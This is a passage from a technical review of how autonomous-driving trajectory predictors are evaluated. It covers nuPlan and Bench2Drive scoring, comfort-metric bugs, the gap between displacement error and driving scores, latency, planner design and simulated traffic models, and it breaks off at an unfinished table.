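The table's figures are minimums, since braking at those rates brings the two cars to the same speed just as they touch. Keeping the TTC above 0.95 seconds throughout requires braking at about 3.7 m/s² with a two-second delay. With a three-second delay it is impossible, because the TTC is already too low when braking starts.

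On braking alone, then, nuPlan gives the same comfort score to a predictor that predicts the cut-in in time and one that predicts it two seconds late. The jerk limit might separate them. If the late car's braking builds up no faster than 4.13 m/s³, it has to reach about 5.4 m/s² to avoid contact, so the car breaks either the jerk limit or the braking limit. But *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that nuPlan calculates jerk over a 1.5-second window, and this smoothing could let sudden braking pass. A measure that records the size of the braking or jerk, like the averages in the Warwick merging test, would show the difference more reliably.

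### Measuring progress

nuPlan measures how far the ego vehicle gets along the route that the human driver took, and divides this by the human's own progress:

$$\text{EP} = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\max(p_{\text{ego}},\, 0.1)}{\max(p_{\text{human}},\, 0.1)}\right)$$

Both distances are in metres, and the 0.1 prevents division by zero. A separate score falls the longer the car speeds and the further it exceeds the limit. The two criteria conflict when the human driver was speeding. If the human drove at 36 metres per second where the limit was 33, a car that obeys the limit gets at most 0.92 for progress. Dauner and colleagues found that the recorded drivers broke the limit often enough to make a perfect overall score practically impossible.

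### From criteria to a verdict

nuPlan combines the criteria in two stages. It multiplies together the results of the hard checks, $m$, and then multiplies the product by a weighted average of the other scores, $s$. In the form that Dauner and colleagues give, this is

$$\text{score} = \prod_{k} m_k \times \frac{5\,s_{\text{TTC}} + 5\,s_{\text{progress}} + 4\,s_{\text{speed limit}} + 2\,s_{\text{comfort}}}{16}$$

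The score becomes zero if the car has an at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, leaves the drivable area, drives more than 6 metres against oncoming traffic, or makes less than 20% of the human driver's progress. Hitting a single object such as a traffic cone halves the score. The final score is the mean over all scenarios.

Setting a scenario's score to zero after a **hard failure**, such as a crash, can reverse a ranking. If a cautious predictor's car never crashes but makes only 80% of the human's progress in each of 100 merges, the predictor scores 0.94. A bolder predictor whose car crashes in eight merges but is otherwise perfect scores 0.92. Without the zero rule, a crash might lose only the TTC points, and the bolder predictor would rank first with 0.98. But a crash zeroes only the scenario it happens in. With two crashes instead of eight, the bolder predictor would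 score 0.98 and rank above the one that never crashes.

Benchmarks differ in how heavily they penalize a crash. Bench2Drive, which tests driving models on 220 short routes in the simulator CARLA, multiplies the completed share of each route by a penalty factor for every infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that hits another vehicle and then finishes the route gets 60 points, while a car that drives half the route without an infraction and then stops gets 50.

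Weights matter most when every car avoids a hard failure. In nuPlan, a car that makes only 21% of the human driver's progress but is otherwise faultless scores 0.75. A car that keeps up with the human, and whose only fault is one moment of short TTC, scores 0.69. If the weight for progress were 10 rather than 5, the first car would score 0.62 and the second 0.76. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the later nuPlan paper, calls the scoring an initial proposal and says the team tuned it by hand for its own dataset and simulator.

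NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, scores a single four-second plan against recorded traffic. Its second version gives two comfort checks a combined weight of 4 out of 16, twice comfort's share in nuPlan, according to the formula in *Drive-JEPA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). One check joins the last 1.5 seconds of the human driver's motion to the start of the plan, so an abrupt change between the two counts as discomfort.

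**Normalised scores** depend on which models are in the comparison. A common method gives the best model 1 and the worst 0 on each criterion, places the others in between, and averages each model's scores. Suppose predictor A leads to 2 crashes and a mean travel time of 30 seconds, while B leads to 4 crashes and 27 seconds.

| Models in the comparison | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
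| A, B and a model with 12 crashes and 28 s | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| A, B and a model with 3 crashes and 60 s | 0.95 | 0.50 |

A and B drive the same way in all three rows. Adding a crash-prone model makes B's extra crashes look minor, and adding a slow model does the same for A's extra three seconds. Such scores can rank models, but they cannot be used with a fixed pass mark like the threshold $c$ in the acceptance formula. A paper that normalises its scores, as *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* does, should therefore also report the raw quantities.

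Counting the scenarios a car passes avoids some of these trade-offs. *nuPlan-R* (2025) adds two such measures to nuPlan's average. Its success rate is the share of scenarios with a score above zero, and its "All-Core Pass Rate" is the share in which every core criterion scores above 0.5. The cautious predictor with 80% progress has a success rate of 100%, and the bolder one with two crashes has 98%, so their order is the reverse of that by average score. The crawling car does not pass under the All-Core Pass Rate, because its progress of 0.21 is below 0.5. The 2021 nuPlan proposal also considered a hierarchy of criteria. If collisions came first, no gain in speed could make up for an extra crash.

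### Why a stationary car does well

A parked car has no acceleration, jerk or yaw rate, so it meets every comfort limit. Under nuPlan's rules, it also can't be at fault in a collision, and it never breaks the speed limit. With a full TTC score, its weighted average would be 11/16, or 0.69, the same as that of the brisk car with one short TTC. Its final score is zero only because of the 20% progress rule.

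That rule works only if the human driver moved. If the recorded driver was waiting in a queue, the progress formula divides 0.1 by 0.1, and a stationary car gets a perfect score. This score is correct if the car should wait, but the tester can't use it to judge the predictor.

Bench2Drive's comfort measure had a more serious version of this problem. Bench2Drive adopted nuPlan's six limits, but its routes are much longer than nuPlan's scenarios, and almost every driving system would have failed if a single violation failed a whole route. Bench2Drive therefore split each drive into one-second segments and reported the share of segments within the limits, which means that a stuck car adds another comfortable segment every second.

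Errors in the code made the effect stronger. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues list several:

- The code assumes ten measurements a second, but CARLA records twenty, which doubles all jerk values.
- It smooths the signals over a much shorter window than nuPlan does, so noise looks like jerk.
- It compares yaw rates in degrees per second with limits in radians per second. A car fails if it turns faster than 0.95 degrees per second, and at that rate a right-angle turn would take a minute and a half.
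- It never takes the derivative that would turn yaw rate into yaw acceleration.

Moving cars consequently failed almost all the time. The team reran eight models on all 220 routes and found that the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the share of time that a model spent standing still. Repairing the code lowered this to 0.66. The team then divided each route into 100 sections of equal length and scored comfort per section, so that a stationary car earns nothing, and the correlation fell to 0.06. Five of the eight models show how much the ranking moved:

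| Model | Driving score | Time stationary | Original comfort | Comfort by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 46.2 | 47.6% | 46.0 | 37.2 |
| UniAD | 37.6 | 45.7% | 39.3 | 72.9 |
| SimLingo | 87.7 | 32.2% | 31.7 | 25.9 |
| PDM-Lite | 96.6 | 20.4% | 22.8 | 35.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 87.2 | 7.1% | 7.8 | 50.3 |

VAD fell from first place among the eight to fifth, and SparseDriveV2 rose from last to fourth. UniAD still did well even though it completed only 11% of the routes successfully, which shows that a smooth ride can go with poor driving.

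The team acknowledges that scoring by distance removes the effect of standing still by design, so the fall to 0.06 does not prove that the new measure captures comfort. They also compared the scores with the models' speed relative to the surrounding traffic, since faster driving should be less comfortable. The new score fell as speed rose, with a correlation of −0.69, while the original score showed no clear relationship. This is reasonable but modest evidence from eight models, and comparing the scores with passengers' own ratings would be a stronger test.

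The correction also weakens the claim that better driving comes at the expense of comfort. With the original measure, comfort fell as driving score rose (−0.73). With the new measure, and after allowing for differences in speed, the team found no such relationship, although eight models are too few to rule out a weak one. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues left Bench2Drive's comfort score out of the paper on their own planner. Others still report it, including *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which used the official code to calculate it.

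*Comfortably Stuck* raises doubts about the driving score as well. On a ten-route subset, the team ran a car that ignored all its sensors and drove towards the next point on the route at 5 metres per second. It scored 48.6, against 53.4 for UniAD and 52.4 for VAD. Part of UniAD's score came from the benchmark's controller, which often replaced the model's steering with its own. When the team disabled these overrides, UniAD's score fell to 19.8 and VAD's barely changed. Because the car that ignored its sensors would have met a pass mark of 45 on these routes, a pass mark should be compared with a trivial baseline's score.

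### Progress and collisions as predictors of the driving score

A test that takes little computation can score both progress and collisions, so it is useful to know which score better predicts how a model drives in a full simulation. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results from NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. They call NAVSIM open-loop because each model plans only once and the recorded traffic does not react. Eight of the 15 methods had complete results on both benchmarks. They calculated the rank correlation between each NAVSIM score and Bench2Drive's driving score, where 1 means that both rank the methods in the same order.

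| NAVSIM score | Rank correlation with driving score | Range among the eight methods |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.83 | 78.7–91.3 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.71 | 91.9–99.0 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 | 92.9–97.2 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.45 | 97.8–99.5 |

Progress was the best single guide of the four criteria, and collisions were the worst. This doesn't show that collisions matter less, because all eight methods avoided them in about 98% of cases or more, which left little to rank them by. Comfort separated the methods even less, because they all scored at least 99.9. UniAD was among them, yet it scored only 39 for comfort in Bench2Drive, although both benchmarks took their limits from the same source. A comfort score therefore means little without the program that produced it.

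The low correlation for collisions is also largely due to one method, SafeDrive, which had the best collision score of the eight but came only fifth in Bench2Drive. Without it, the correlation rises to about 0.67 for collisions and 0.89 for progress, which narrows the gap between them.

Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's result to excessive caution, since Bench2Drive applies a penalty factor of 0.7 for driving too slowly. That explanation fits poorly with their description of the scores, which come from a version of the rules that reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit, so slowness should lower them much less. The choice of rules alone can raise the score of Hydra-NeXt, another of the eight methods, from 65.9 with the slow-driving penalty to 73.9 without it. SafeDrive may still lose points by getting stuck, but the comparison can't establish this.

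Progress also has a built-in advantage because the driving score starts from the completed share of the route. A model that tends to keep moving will do well on both benchmarks for that reason alone. The exact correlations deserve little weight because they are based on eight methods, and the driving score can vary by about five points between runs of the same model.

The Bench2Drive comfort study and this comparison both concern models that plan the ego vehicle's own path, so neither measures how a traffic predictor affects driving. Their lessons about scoring probably apply to predictors too, because almost any planner will slow down if the predictor wrongly predicts that every neighbouring car will cut in. The collision and comfort scores could then be excellent, and only the progress score would reveal the bad forecasts.

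## What prediction error says about driving performance

Two groups have put a range of predictors into the same simulated car, and both found that displacement error is a poor guide to how well the car drives. If it were a reliable guide, developers could skip most of the simulated driving described above. The two groups explain the mismatch differently.

### Eight predictors in crowded city streets

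Tran, Wu and colleagues picked ten predictors for *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* but could drive with only eight, because the other two took too long to compute. Two of the eight extrapolate, one at constant velocity and the other at constant acceleration. Two look up the most similar trajectories in a database. The other four are neural networks, and two of these, HiVT and LaneGCN, also use the road map. The team trained the predictors on traffic from SUMMIT, the simulator they later drove in, so a difference between real and simulated traffic can't explain poor driving.

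Each predictor drove 50 scenarios per experiment, among simulated cars, cyclists and pedestrians that reacted to the ego vehicle. The team used two planners:

- RVO works out which velocities would lead to a collision if everyone moved as forecast, and picks the safe velocity closest to its target. It looks only a short way ahead and carries nothing over from one step to the next.
- DESPOT searches a tree of possible futures, allows for random deviations in everyone's motion, and weighs safety, speed and comfort across the tree.

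Both planners controlled only the car's speed, up to 6 metres per second (22 km/h), while a separate rule steered it along a fixed path. The car therefore never had to choose a gap and change lanes into it, as it would in a highway merge.

DESPOT rarely caused a real collision, so the team counted a "collision" whenever the ego vehicle was within 1 metre of another road user. The safety score is the share of time steps when this happened. It measures how close the car drives to others, so a car queuing half a metre behind a bus is penalised at every step. The overall driving score is the normalised average described earlier, with speed as the measure of efficiency.

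ADE on recorded traffic had almost no relation to the driving score with RVO. LaneGCN had the lowest error, 0.64 metres, and scored 0.764. One of the look-up predictors had twice the error and scored 0.765. Constant acceleration had the best score, 0.775, with an error of 1.0 metres. With DESPOT, predictors with larger errors tended to get higher driving scores. Tran and colleagues reject the idea that error itself improves driving, because nothing about driving would explain such an effect.

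### The dynamics gap

Tran and colleagues attribute most of the mismatch to what they call the dynamics gap. A predictor influences how the ego vehicle drives, and the ego vehicle influences the traffic that the predictor has to forecast next. Suppose predictor A forecasts that the van on the main carriageway will brake, and predictor B forecasts that it will hold its speed. With A, the ego vehicle pulls out and the van has to brake, whereas with B, the ego vehicle waits and the van drives on. Both forecasts come true, but in a recording the van did only one of these things, so one predictor gets a large error.

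To measure the effect, the team calculated ADE again during the simulated drives, comparing each forecast with what the reacting traffic then did. They call this dynamic ADE, and the usual figure static ADE. The table shows how each kind of error correlates with the driving score. A correlation of −1 would mean that error predicted the score perfectly. The values are calculated from the changes in correlation that the paper reports.

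| Error measure | RVO | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| Static ADE | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| Static minADE (best of six) | −0.70 | +0.20 |
| Dynamic ADE | −0.77 | −0.51 |

With RVO, the correlation between static ADE and driving performance differs from perfect agreement by 1.00, and switching to dynamic ADE removes 0.77 of that difference. With DESPOT, the switch removes 1.16 of 1.65. Tran and colleagues attribute these shares of the mismatch, 77.0% and 70.3%, to the dynamics gap.

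The percentages overlap, so they don't add up to 100. The team tested three other factors in the same way: scoring the best of several trajectories, counting only the vehicles that could affect the plan, and including vehicles that were partly hidden. With RVO, the four changes add up to 1.42, more than the total of 1.00. Scoring the best of six trajectories (minADE) closes 70% of the mismatch with RVO without any interactive simulation. The evidence that the dynamics gap dominates comes mainly from DESPOT, where minADE helps much less. But even dynamic ADE reaches a correlation of only −0.51 there, and with eight predictors a correlation of that size would occur by chance about one time in five.

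Part of the correlation could also arise because bad driving increases prediction error. A car that brakes erratically makes the drivers around it brake and swerve, so they become harder to predict. Dynamic ADE then rises even if the predictor's first forecast was no worse than those of other predictors.

The dynamics gap is still a real problem for recorded tests, because the van example requires only that a driver reacts. But dynamic ADE doesn't save any work, because a developer can calculate it only by letting the car drive in simulation, which also produces the driving score.

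### Fast predictors leave more time to plan

In the experiments above, every predictor supplied the same number of forecasts, however long they took. Tran and colleagues then gave DESPOT a time limit. The simulator advanced 0.03 seconds per step and then waited for the planner, and the team varied the wait. At a tick rate of 30 steps a second, the planner had about 33 milliseconds per step, roughly what it would have in a moving car. At 3 steps a second it had ten times as long, and at 1 step a second thirty times. The table gives the driving scores for six of the eight predictors.

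| Predictor | Time per forecast | 33 ms per step | 333 ms per step | 1 s per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM (small neural network) | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | 24 ms | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| Look-up with neighbours | 248 ms | 0.530 | 0.633 | 0.677 |

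DESPOT needs new forecasts for every future it explores. In 33 milliseconds, it can call a 1-millisecond predictor about thirty times but HiVT only once. A planner using HiVT therefore gets a better forecast of one future but can't compare it with others in that time. With a full second per step, HiVT's disadvantage against constant acceleration shrinks from 0.12 to 0.03.

Even when the simulation ran at one-thirtieth of real time, the best predictor was still one that takes only a few lines of code. The low driving speed probably makes simple predictors look better than they would at higher speeds, because a car at 22 km/h can stop within a few metres, so forecasts several seconds ahead matter less than they would on a motorway. The low speed doesn't affect the basic trade-off, which would apply to any planner that calls its predictor many times per decision. RVO calls its predictor once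 per decision, and its results did not depend on the time limit.

In a real car, a slow predictor also produces outdated forecasts, because the surrounding vehicles keep moving while it computes. The clearest measurements of the effect of delay come from end-to-end models, which have no separate predictor. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) added artificial delays to such a model. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed at least 91% of its routes. At 150 milliseconds collisions rose sharply, and at 200 milliseconds the car completed at most 8% of its routes and collided in at least 83%. The delay at which driving fails will depend on speed and on the controller, but these results show that a small increase in delay can make driving much worse.

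*Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) also found that delay substantially worsens driving, and that variation in the delay from frame to frame causes additional harm. Delay had little effect on the car's average speed, so a test that measured only progress would have missed the problem.

The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) puts the limit for a safe response at 100 milliseconds, which perception and prediction have to share. It criticises much of the research on predictors for reporting how accurate they are but not how long they take to run.

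### Perfect forecasts and collisions

Bouzidi and colleagues tested newer predictors at more realistic speeds. They took three transformer networks, MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot, and built a smaller version of each. They trained the predictors on four public datasets, which they combined using UniTraj, a framework that converts driving datasets into one format. They left out nuPlan, where the cars would later drive, so that the predictors had to work on unfamiliar roads, as they would in practice. Each predictor took one second of motion as input and forecast the next six.

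The 50 interactive scenes, each 15 seconds long, included merges, lane changes, intersections and pedestrian crossings. The table gives the best-of-six errors on test data from the training datasets and during the simulated drives, then the share of scenes with an at-fault collision and the nuPlan score for each planner. The kinematic predictor has two error values, one for plain constant velocity and one for a version that produces six trajectories by varying the turn and acceleration.

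| Predictor | minADE, recorded (m) | minADE, simulated (m) | Single-trajectory planner: collisions, score | Contingency planner: collisions, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 0 | 12%, 0.746 | 2%, 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 0.87 | 14%, 0.654 | 6%, 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.60 | 0.94 | 12%, 0.697 | 8%, 0.818 |
| AutoBot | 0.60 | 1.07 | 14%, 0.585 | 8%, 0.790 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 0.98 | 16%, 0.697 | 2%, 0.850 |
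| Kinematic | 3.89 / 2.23 | 2.93 / 1.52 | 18%, 0.697 | 4%, 0.748 |

Wayformer was the most accurate learned predictor, but with the single-trajectory planner its driving score was lower than the kinematic predictor's. MTR and AutoBot had the same error on recorded data, but their driving scores differed by 0.11. The dynamics gap, as Tran and colleagues define it, can't explain these mismatches. No driver in this simulator reacted to the ego vehicle, so the other vehicles' true trajectories were the same however it drove.

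The oracle's collisions are the clearest sign that something other than forecasting limits driving performance. The planner was given every vehicle's exact future position, and the car still had an at-fault collision in six of the 50 scenes. Replayed traffic is part of the problem, and *NuPlan* attributes most failures in this kind of simulation to it. But with the same replayed traffic and perfect forecasts, the contingency planner had a collision in only one scene, so at least five of the six collisions were avoidable.

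The difference between the planners suggests how this can happen. The single-trajectory planner rewards progress and penalizes closeness to another vehicle's predicted position. The reward can outweigh the penalty, so the best-scoring path may pass too close to the other vehicle even when the forecast is exact. The contingency planner first works out which corridors of free road the car can reach, then plans inside them.

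Most of the contingency planner's advantage over the other planner may come from the corridors, or from slightly slower driving, rather than from better use of uncertain forecasts. With an oracle, it scored 0.135 higher, even though an oracle gives only one future and preparing for several can't have helped. With MTR, which predicts several futures, it scored 0.121 higher.

MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR but scored higher with the contingency planner, 0.850 against 0.818. MTR's car collided in four of the fifty scenes and MTR-Mini's in one. Each collision lowers the average by up to 0.02, so the three extra collisions could account for the whole difference, and with only fifty scenes the margin of error is wide. With the other planner, the two scored the same and MTR-Mini had more collisions. Bouzidi and colleagues suspect that large models overfit the prediction benchmarks. They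 may be right, but it is safer to conclude that MTR's extra 56 million parameters did not visibly improve the driving, while raising the computing time from 37 to 60 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card.

### What different planners need from a forecast

Suppose a predictor gives the van a 52% chance of holding its speed and a 48% chance of braking to make room. A single-trajectory planner discards the second possibility and plans to merge behind the van. A tenth of a second later, the probabilities are 49% and 51%, so the planner discards the first possibility and plans to merge in front. For this planner, the most probable trajectory has to be correct and stay the same unless the van really does something new.

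With a contingency planner, both sets of probabilities lead to nearly the same action, because all its plans begin with the same commands. The van's actual manoeuvre has to be somewhere in the predicted set, but its rank matters much less. minADE also favours sets that include the actual manoeuvre, which may be why the learned predictors all beat the kinematic one with this planner but not with the single-trajectory planner.

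Each extra trajectory that the planner must allow for restricts what the car can do. The six-trajectory kinematic predictor applies the same turns and changes of speed to every vehicle, regardless of the road, so the planner has to prepare for manoeuvres that no driver would make. With the contingency planner, the car using kinematic forecasts collided in only two scenes, half as many as with MTR. It scored low because it was the slowest of all, at 7.9 metres per second, and had the highest jerk.

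Planners that use the predictor's own estimate of uncertainty also need that estimate to be accurate. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) built a planner that keeps the ego vehicle out of the area predicted to contain another vehicle with a chosen probability. If the predictor is too unsure, this area grows and the car holds back. If it is too confident, the car drives close to vehicles that may not be where it expects them. They compared two related neural networks, Trajectron++ and HAICU, with a constant-velocity predictor in nuPlan, using reactive traffic. Forecasts and plans extended either three or eight seconds ahead, and minADE is the lowest average displacement error among five predicted trajectories.

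| Predictor | minADE, 3 s (m) | Driving score, 3 s | minADE, 8 s (m) | Driving score, 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.33 | 0.64 | 4.71 | 0.55 |
| HAICU | 0.38 | 0.72 | 5.70 | 0.79 |
| Constant velocity | 0.57 | 0.70 | 3.87 | 0.72 |

At three seconds, the most accurate predictor produced the worst driving, and at eight seconds, the least accurate produced the best. Only the gap between HAICU and Trajectron++ at eight seconds is large compared with the reported standard errors of 0.04 to 0.06. Shah and colleagues attribute this gap to HAICU's better likelihood, a measure of how probable each forecast had made the motion that followed. But their constant-velocity baseline doesn't fit this explanation, because it had by far the worst likelihood of the three predictors and still came second in driving.

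Another experiment gives more direct evidence that the width of the forecast affects the drive. The team shrank HAICU's variances to a third but left the predicted positions alone, so ADE would have been the same. Progress rose from 0.60 to 0.68 of the human driver's, and average time to collision fell from 3.2 to 2.4 seconds.

A planner also can't benefit from an accurate forecast if it never considers the manoeuvre the forecast makes possible, such as moving into a gap in the next lane. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, studied PDM-Closed, a planner that generates 15 candidate paths along its current lane and uses forecasts to check them for collisions. On 80 difficult scenes, including lane changes in dense traffic, it scored 42 out of 100. When the team added candidates that move into other lanes, for a total of 60, the score rose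 to 64. With 60 candidates all in the original lane, the score was only 43.

### The dispute over wavering forecasts

Bouzidi and colleagues attribute AutoBot's poor result with the single-trajectory planner to forecasts that jump between possibilities from one moment to the next. Two years earlier, Tran and colleagues had looked for the same effect by comparing forecasts made one frame apart. To their surprise, they found only a weak relation between this temporal consistency and driving performance with both of their planners.

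In the earlier merging example, a wavering forecast makes the car speed up and then brake, which gives good reason to expect a relation. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), another survey, adds that the planner may misinterpret what other drivers intend and become too cautious. Bouzidi and colleagues illustrate a scene in which the forecasts switch back and forth, and the planner drives jerkily and has trouble finding any solution.

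The choice of planner accounts for at least some of the disagreement. RVO chooses a new velocity at every step from short-term forecasts, so a jump of several metres in the forecast for five seconds ahead hardly affects it. DESPOT considers many possible futures, so a change in one of them has limited effect on its decision. The single-trajectory planner in the later study optimises a whole path around one forecast per vehicle, so a jump anywhere along that forecast can change the path. Bouzidi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Across the eight predictors in their results, the correlation between inconsistency and driving score works out at about −0.96 with the single-trajectory planner and −0.30 with the contingency planner.

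The correlation of −0.96 is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it depends heavily on the perfectly steady oracle and the two AutoBot models, which wavered about twice as much as any other network. Among the other five predictors the correlation is about −0.5, but five is too few for that to mean much. The AutoBot models also had by far the worst likelihoods. When a predictor gives several trajectories nearly equal probabilities, their ranking changes easily, so the wavering may result from poorly judged probabilities. These results can't show whether the wavering or the poor probabilities harmed the driving.

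The mix of predictors may also matter. Half of the predictors that Tran and colleagues tested in driving give only one trajectory per vehicle, so they cannot jump between alternatives. A constant-velocity predictor is very consistent, but it will keep mispredicting a van that is braking hard. In a group like this, the effects of consistency and quality can easily cancel out in a correlation.

The two teams also measured different things. Tran and colleagues used the difference between overlapping forecasts. Bouzidi and colleagues took the last moment that two successive forecasts have in common, measured how far the predicted position moved, and divided by the vehicle's speed $v_t$:

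$$\text{TC} = \frac{\lVert \hat{p}^{\,(t)}_{t+N} - \hat{p}^{\,(t+1)}_{t+N} \rVert}{v_t}$$

Here $\hat{p}^{\,(t)}_{t+N}$ is the position forecast at step $t$ for a moment $N$ steps later, and $\hat{p}^{\,(t+1)}_{t+N}$ is the forecast for the same moment made one step later. Dividing by speed weights slow road users heavily. Constant velocity averaged 1.08 on this measure. For a car at 10 metres per second, that would mean the predicted endpoint moved nearly 11 metres in a tenth of a second. The car's measured speed would have to change by almost 2 metres per second in that time. No car can do this, so the average must come largely from road users that were barely moving. The measure may therefore barely reflect the fast vehicles that matter in a merge.

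*Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) defines consistency in terms closer to what a planner has to decide. It classifies each forecast by how two vehicles pass each other, in effect by who goes first. The most likely order may change once, so a predictor can correct itself, but if it then switches back, its forecasts count as inconsistent. Moving the van's predicted position 4 metres further ahead on an empty stretch therefore does not affect consistency, but a half-metre shift that reverses the merging order counts as a change. Some developers of new predictors now report steadiness alongside error. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) reports a lower "fluctuation" score than an earlier model, though that result does not yet show whether a car drives better.

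A controlled experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could add artificial jumps to one predictor's output, leaving its average error and probabilities unchanged, and run it with all four planners. If only the single-trajectory planner drove worse, both teams would be right about the planners they used. That seems the most likely outcome, but the evidence so far is indirect.

### What a low displacement error establishes

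Very bad forecasts do make cars drive badly. Distelzweig and colleagues ran the planner PDM-Closed on 1,118 ordinary nuPlan scenes with replayed traffic. It scored 41 out of 100 with no forecasts, 92.8 with constant-velocity forecasts, and 93.8 with the recorded future. The crudest forecasts thus raised the score by about 52 points, and perfect ones added only one more. Most of these scenes involve little interaction, so the possible gain from better forecasts would be larger in dense merges. But three planners that integrate prediction more closely did no better with perfect forecasts in the difficult scenes, and a fourth did worse even in ordinary ones, falling from 64.5 to 53.7. The fourth planner's learned cost function, which ranks its plans, may have adapted to the errors in the forecasts it was trained on.

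Displacement error is more useful for rejecting poor predictors than for ranking good ones. With the contingency planner, Bouzidi and colleagues found that driving got worse only when the error in simulation exceeded about 1.3 metres. The differences that decide prediction competitions are far smaller. Less than 15 centimetres separates the top 100 entries on one leading benchmark, Argoverse 2, and 8 centimetres separates the top 20 on Waymo's. The 1.3-metre threshold applies to one planner in 50 mostly urban scenes and is not a general safety limit, but these studies give no evidence that a few centimetres affect driving.

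An average can also hide the few errors that matter. Suppose predictor A is off by 0.5 metres for each of 100 vehicles. Predictor B is off by only 0.3 metres for 98 of them, but by 8 metres for each of two vehicles that cut in. B has the lower average error, 0.45 metres, so it would rank higher, but a car using it might brake too late twice. Reporting errors separately for vehicles close to the ego vehicle's path would expose some of these cases, and researchers have also proposed metrics that weight errors by their effect on the plan.

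Da and colleagues consider displacement error often sufficient for judging predictors in simple scenes, such as highways. This is reasonable for a car following its lane, but much less so for a merge or a cut-in, where one driver's decision depends on another's. The Warwick merging test described earlier found that a more accurate predictor gave a safer drive, so lower prediction error can go with safer driving on highways. But the test compared a learned model with a constant-velocity model, which differ much more than two good learned models do.

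The problem also occurs in models that output the ego vehicle's own path instead of forecasting other vehicles. For these models, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only −0.36 between distance error and driving score, too weak to distinguish from chance. UniAD had one of the lowest errors and the second-worst driving score. These models have no separate planner that could reduce or amplify an error's effect, so the choice of planner can't fully explain why error is weakly related to driving score.

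A low displacement error shows that a predictor extrapolates recorded traffic well, on average and on roads like those in the recordings. A developer choosing between MTR and MTR-Mini could reasonably ignore the 4-centimetre difference in their errors. The 23-millisecond difference in computing time is a better reason to prefer the smaller model, provided that it drives as well with the planner the car will use.

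## What the simulator assumes about traffic and about the car

Even when the simulation uses the planner that the car will use on the road, the result of a simulated drive depends on how other vehicles respond to the car and on how well the car senses and moves. Unrealistic assumptions about either can make a poor predictor pass or a good one fail.

### Log replay, rules and learned agents

Log replay moves every other vehicle along its recorded path. It takes little computation and the motion is real, but that motion fits the scene only while the ego vehicle drives much as the original car did. This is why the rear-end crashes mentioned earlier happen when the ego vehicle slows down. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) concludes that replayed traffic greatly overstates how aggressive real drivers are, because it never gives way.

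Rule-based agents do respond. The usual choice is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce jams on German motorways. It calculates a vehicle's acceleration from its speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the vehicle in front, and the speed $\Delta v$ at which that gap is closing:

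$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^{2}, \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ | Speed the driver would choose on an empty road | 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) |
| $a$ | Maximum acceleration | 0.73 m/s² |
| $\delta$ | How late the acceleration tapers off as the car nears $v_0$ | 4 |
| $s_0$ | Gap in standing traffic | 2 m |
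| $T$ | Time gap the driver keeps | 1.6 s |
| $b$ | Comfortable braking | 1.67 m/s² |

The first two terms bring the vehicle up to its chosen speed. The third slows it when the actual gap is small compared with the desired gap $s^*$. When the vehicle travels at 30 metres per second behind a car of equal speed, $s^*$ is 50 metres. If the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, $s^*$ rises to 186 metres, so the vehicle starts braking long before it gets close.

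*Towards learning-based planning* explains that in nuPlan these agents start from their recorded positions and speeds, follow the centre line of their lane and use the IDM only to speed up or slow down. Pedestrians and cyclists do not react, because the benchmark's developers found their behaviour too hard to model.

Learned agents take their behaviour from recordings, and the model that moves them is often a trajectory predictor. The simulator moves each vehicle along the start of its forecast, then runs the predictor again from the new positions. Chang, Hu and colleagues tried this at a roundabout in *Analyzing and Enhancing Closed-loop Stability in Reactive Simulation* (2022). The simulated cars drove jerkily or left the road after a few steps because small errors fed back into the next forecast. The traffic became more stable when the network output accelerations instead of positions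 and when the team averaged each new trajectory with the previous one. Newer learned agents are much better, but Rahmani and colleagues note that popular simulators still typically use simple rules or replay.

### The same merge in each kind of traffic

Suppose the van is again approaching at 30 metres per second. The ego vehicle pulls out in front of it, then holds its speed because of a slow truck ahead. In a careful merge, the ego vehicle pulls out 40 metres ahead of the van at 25 metres per second. In a reckless merge, it pulls out 15 metres ahead at 20 metres per second.

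| The van | Careful merge | Reckless merge |
|---|---|---|
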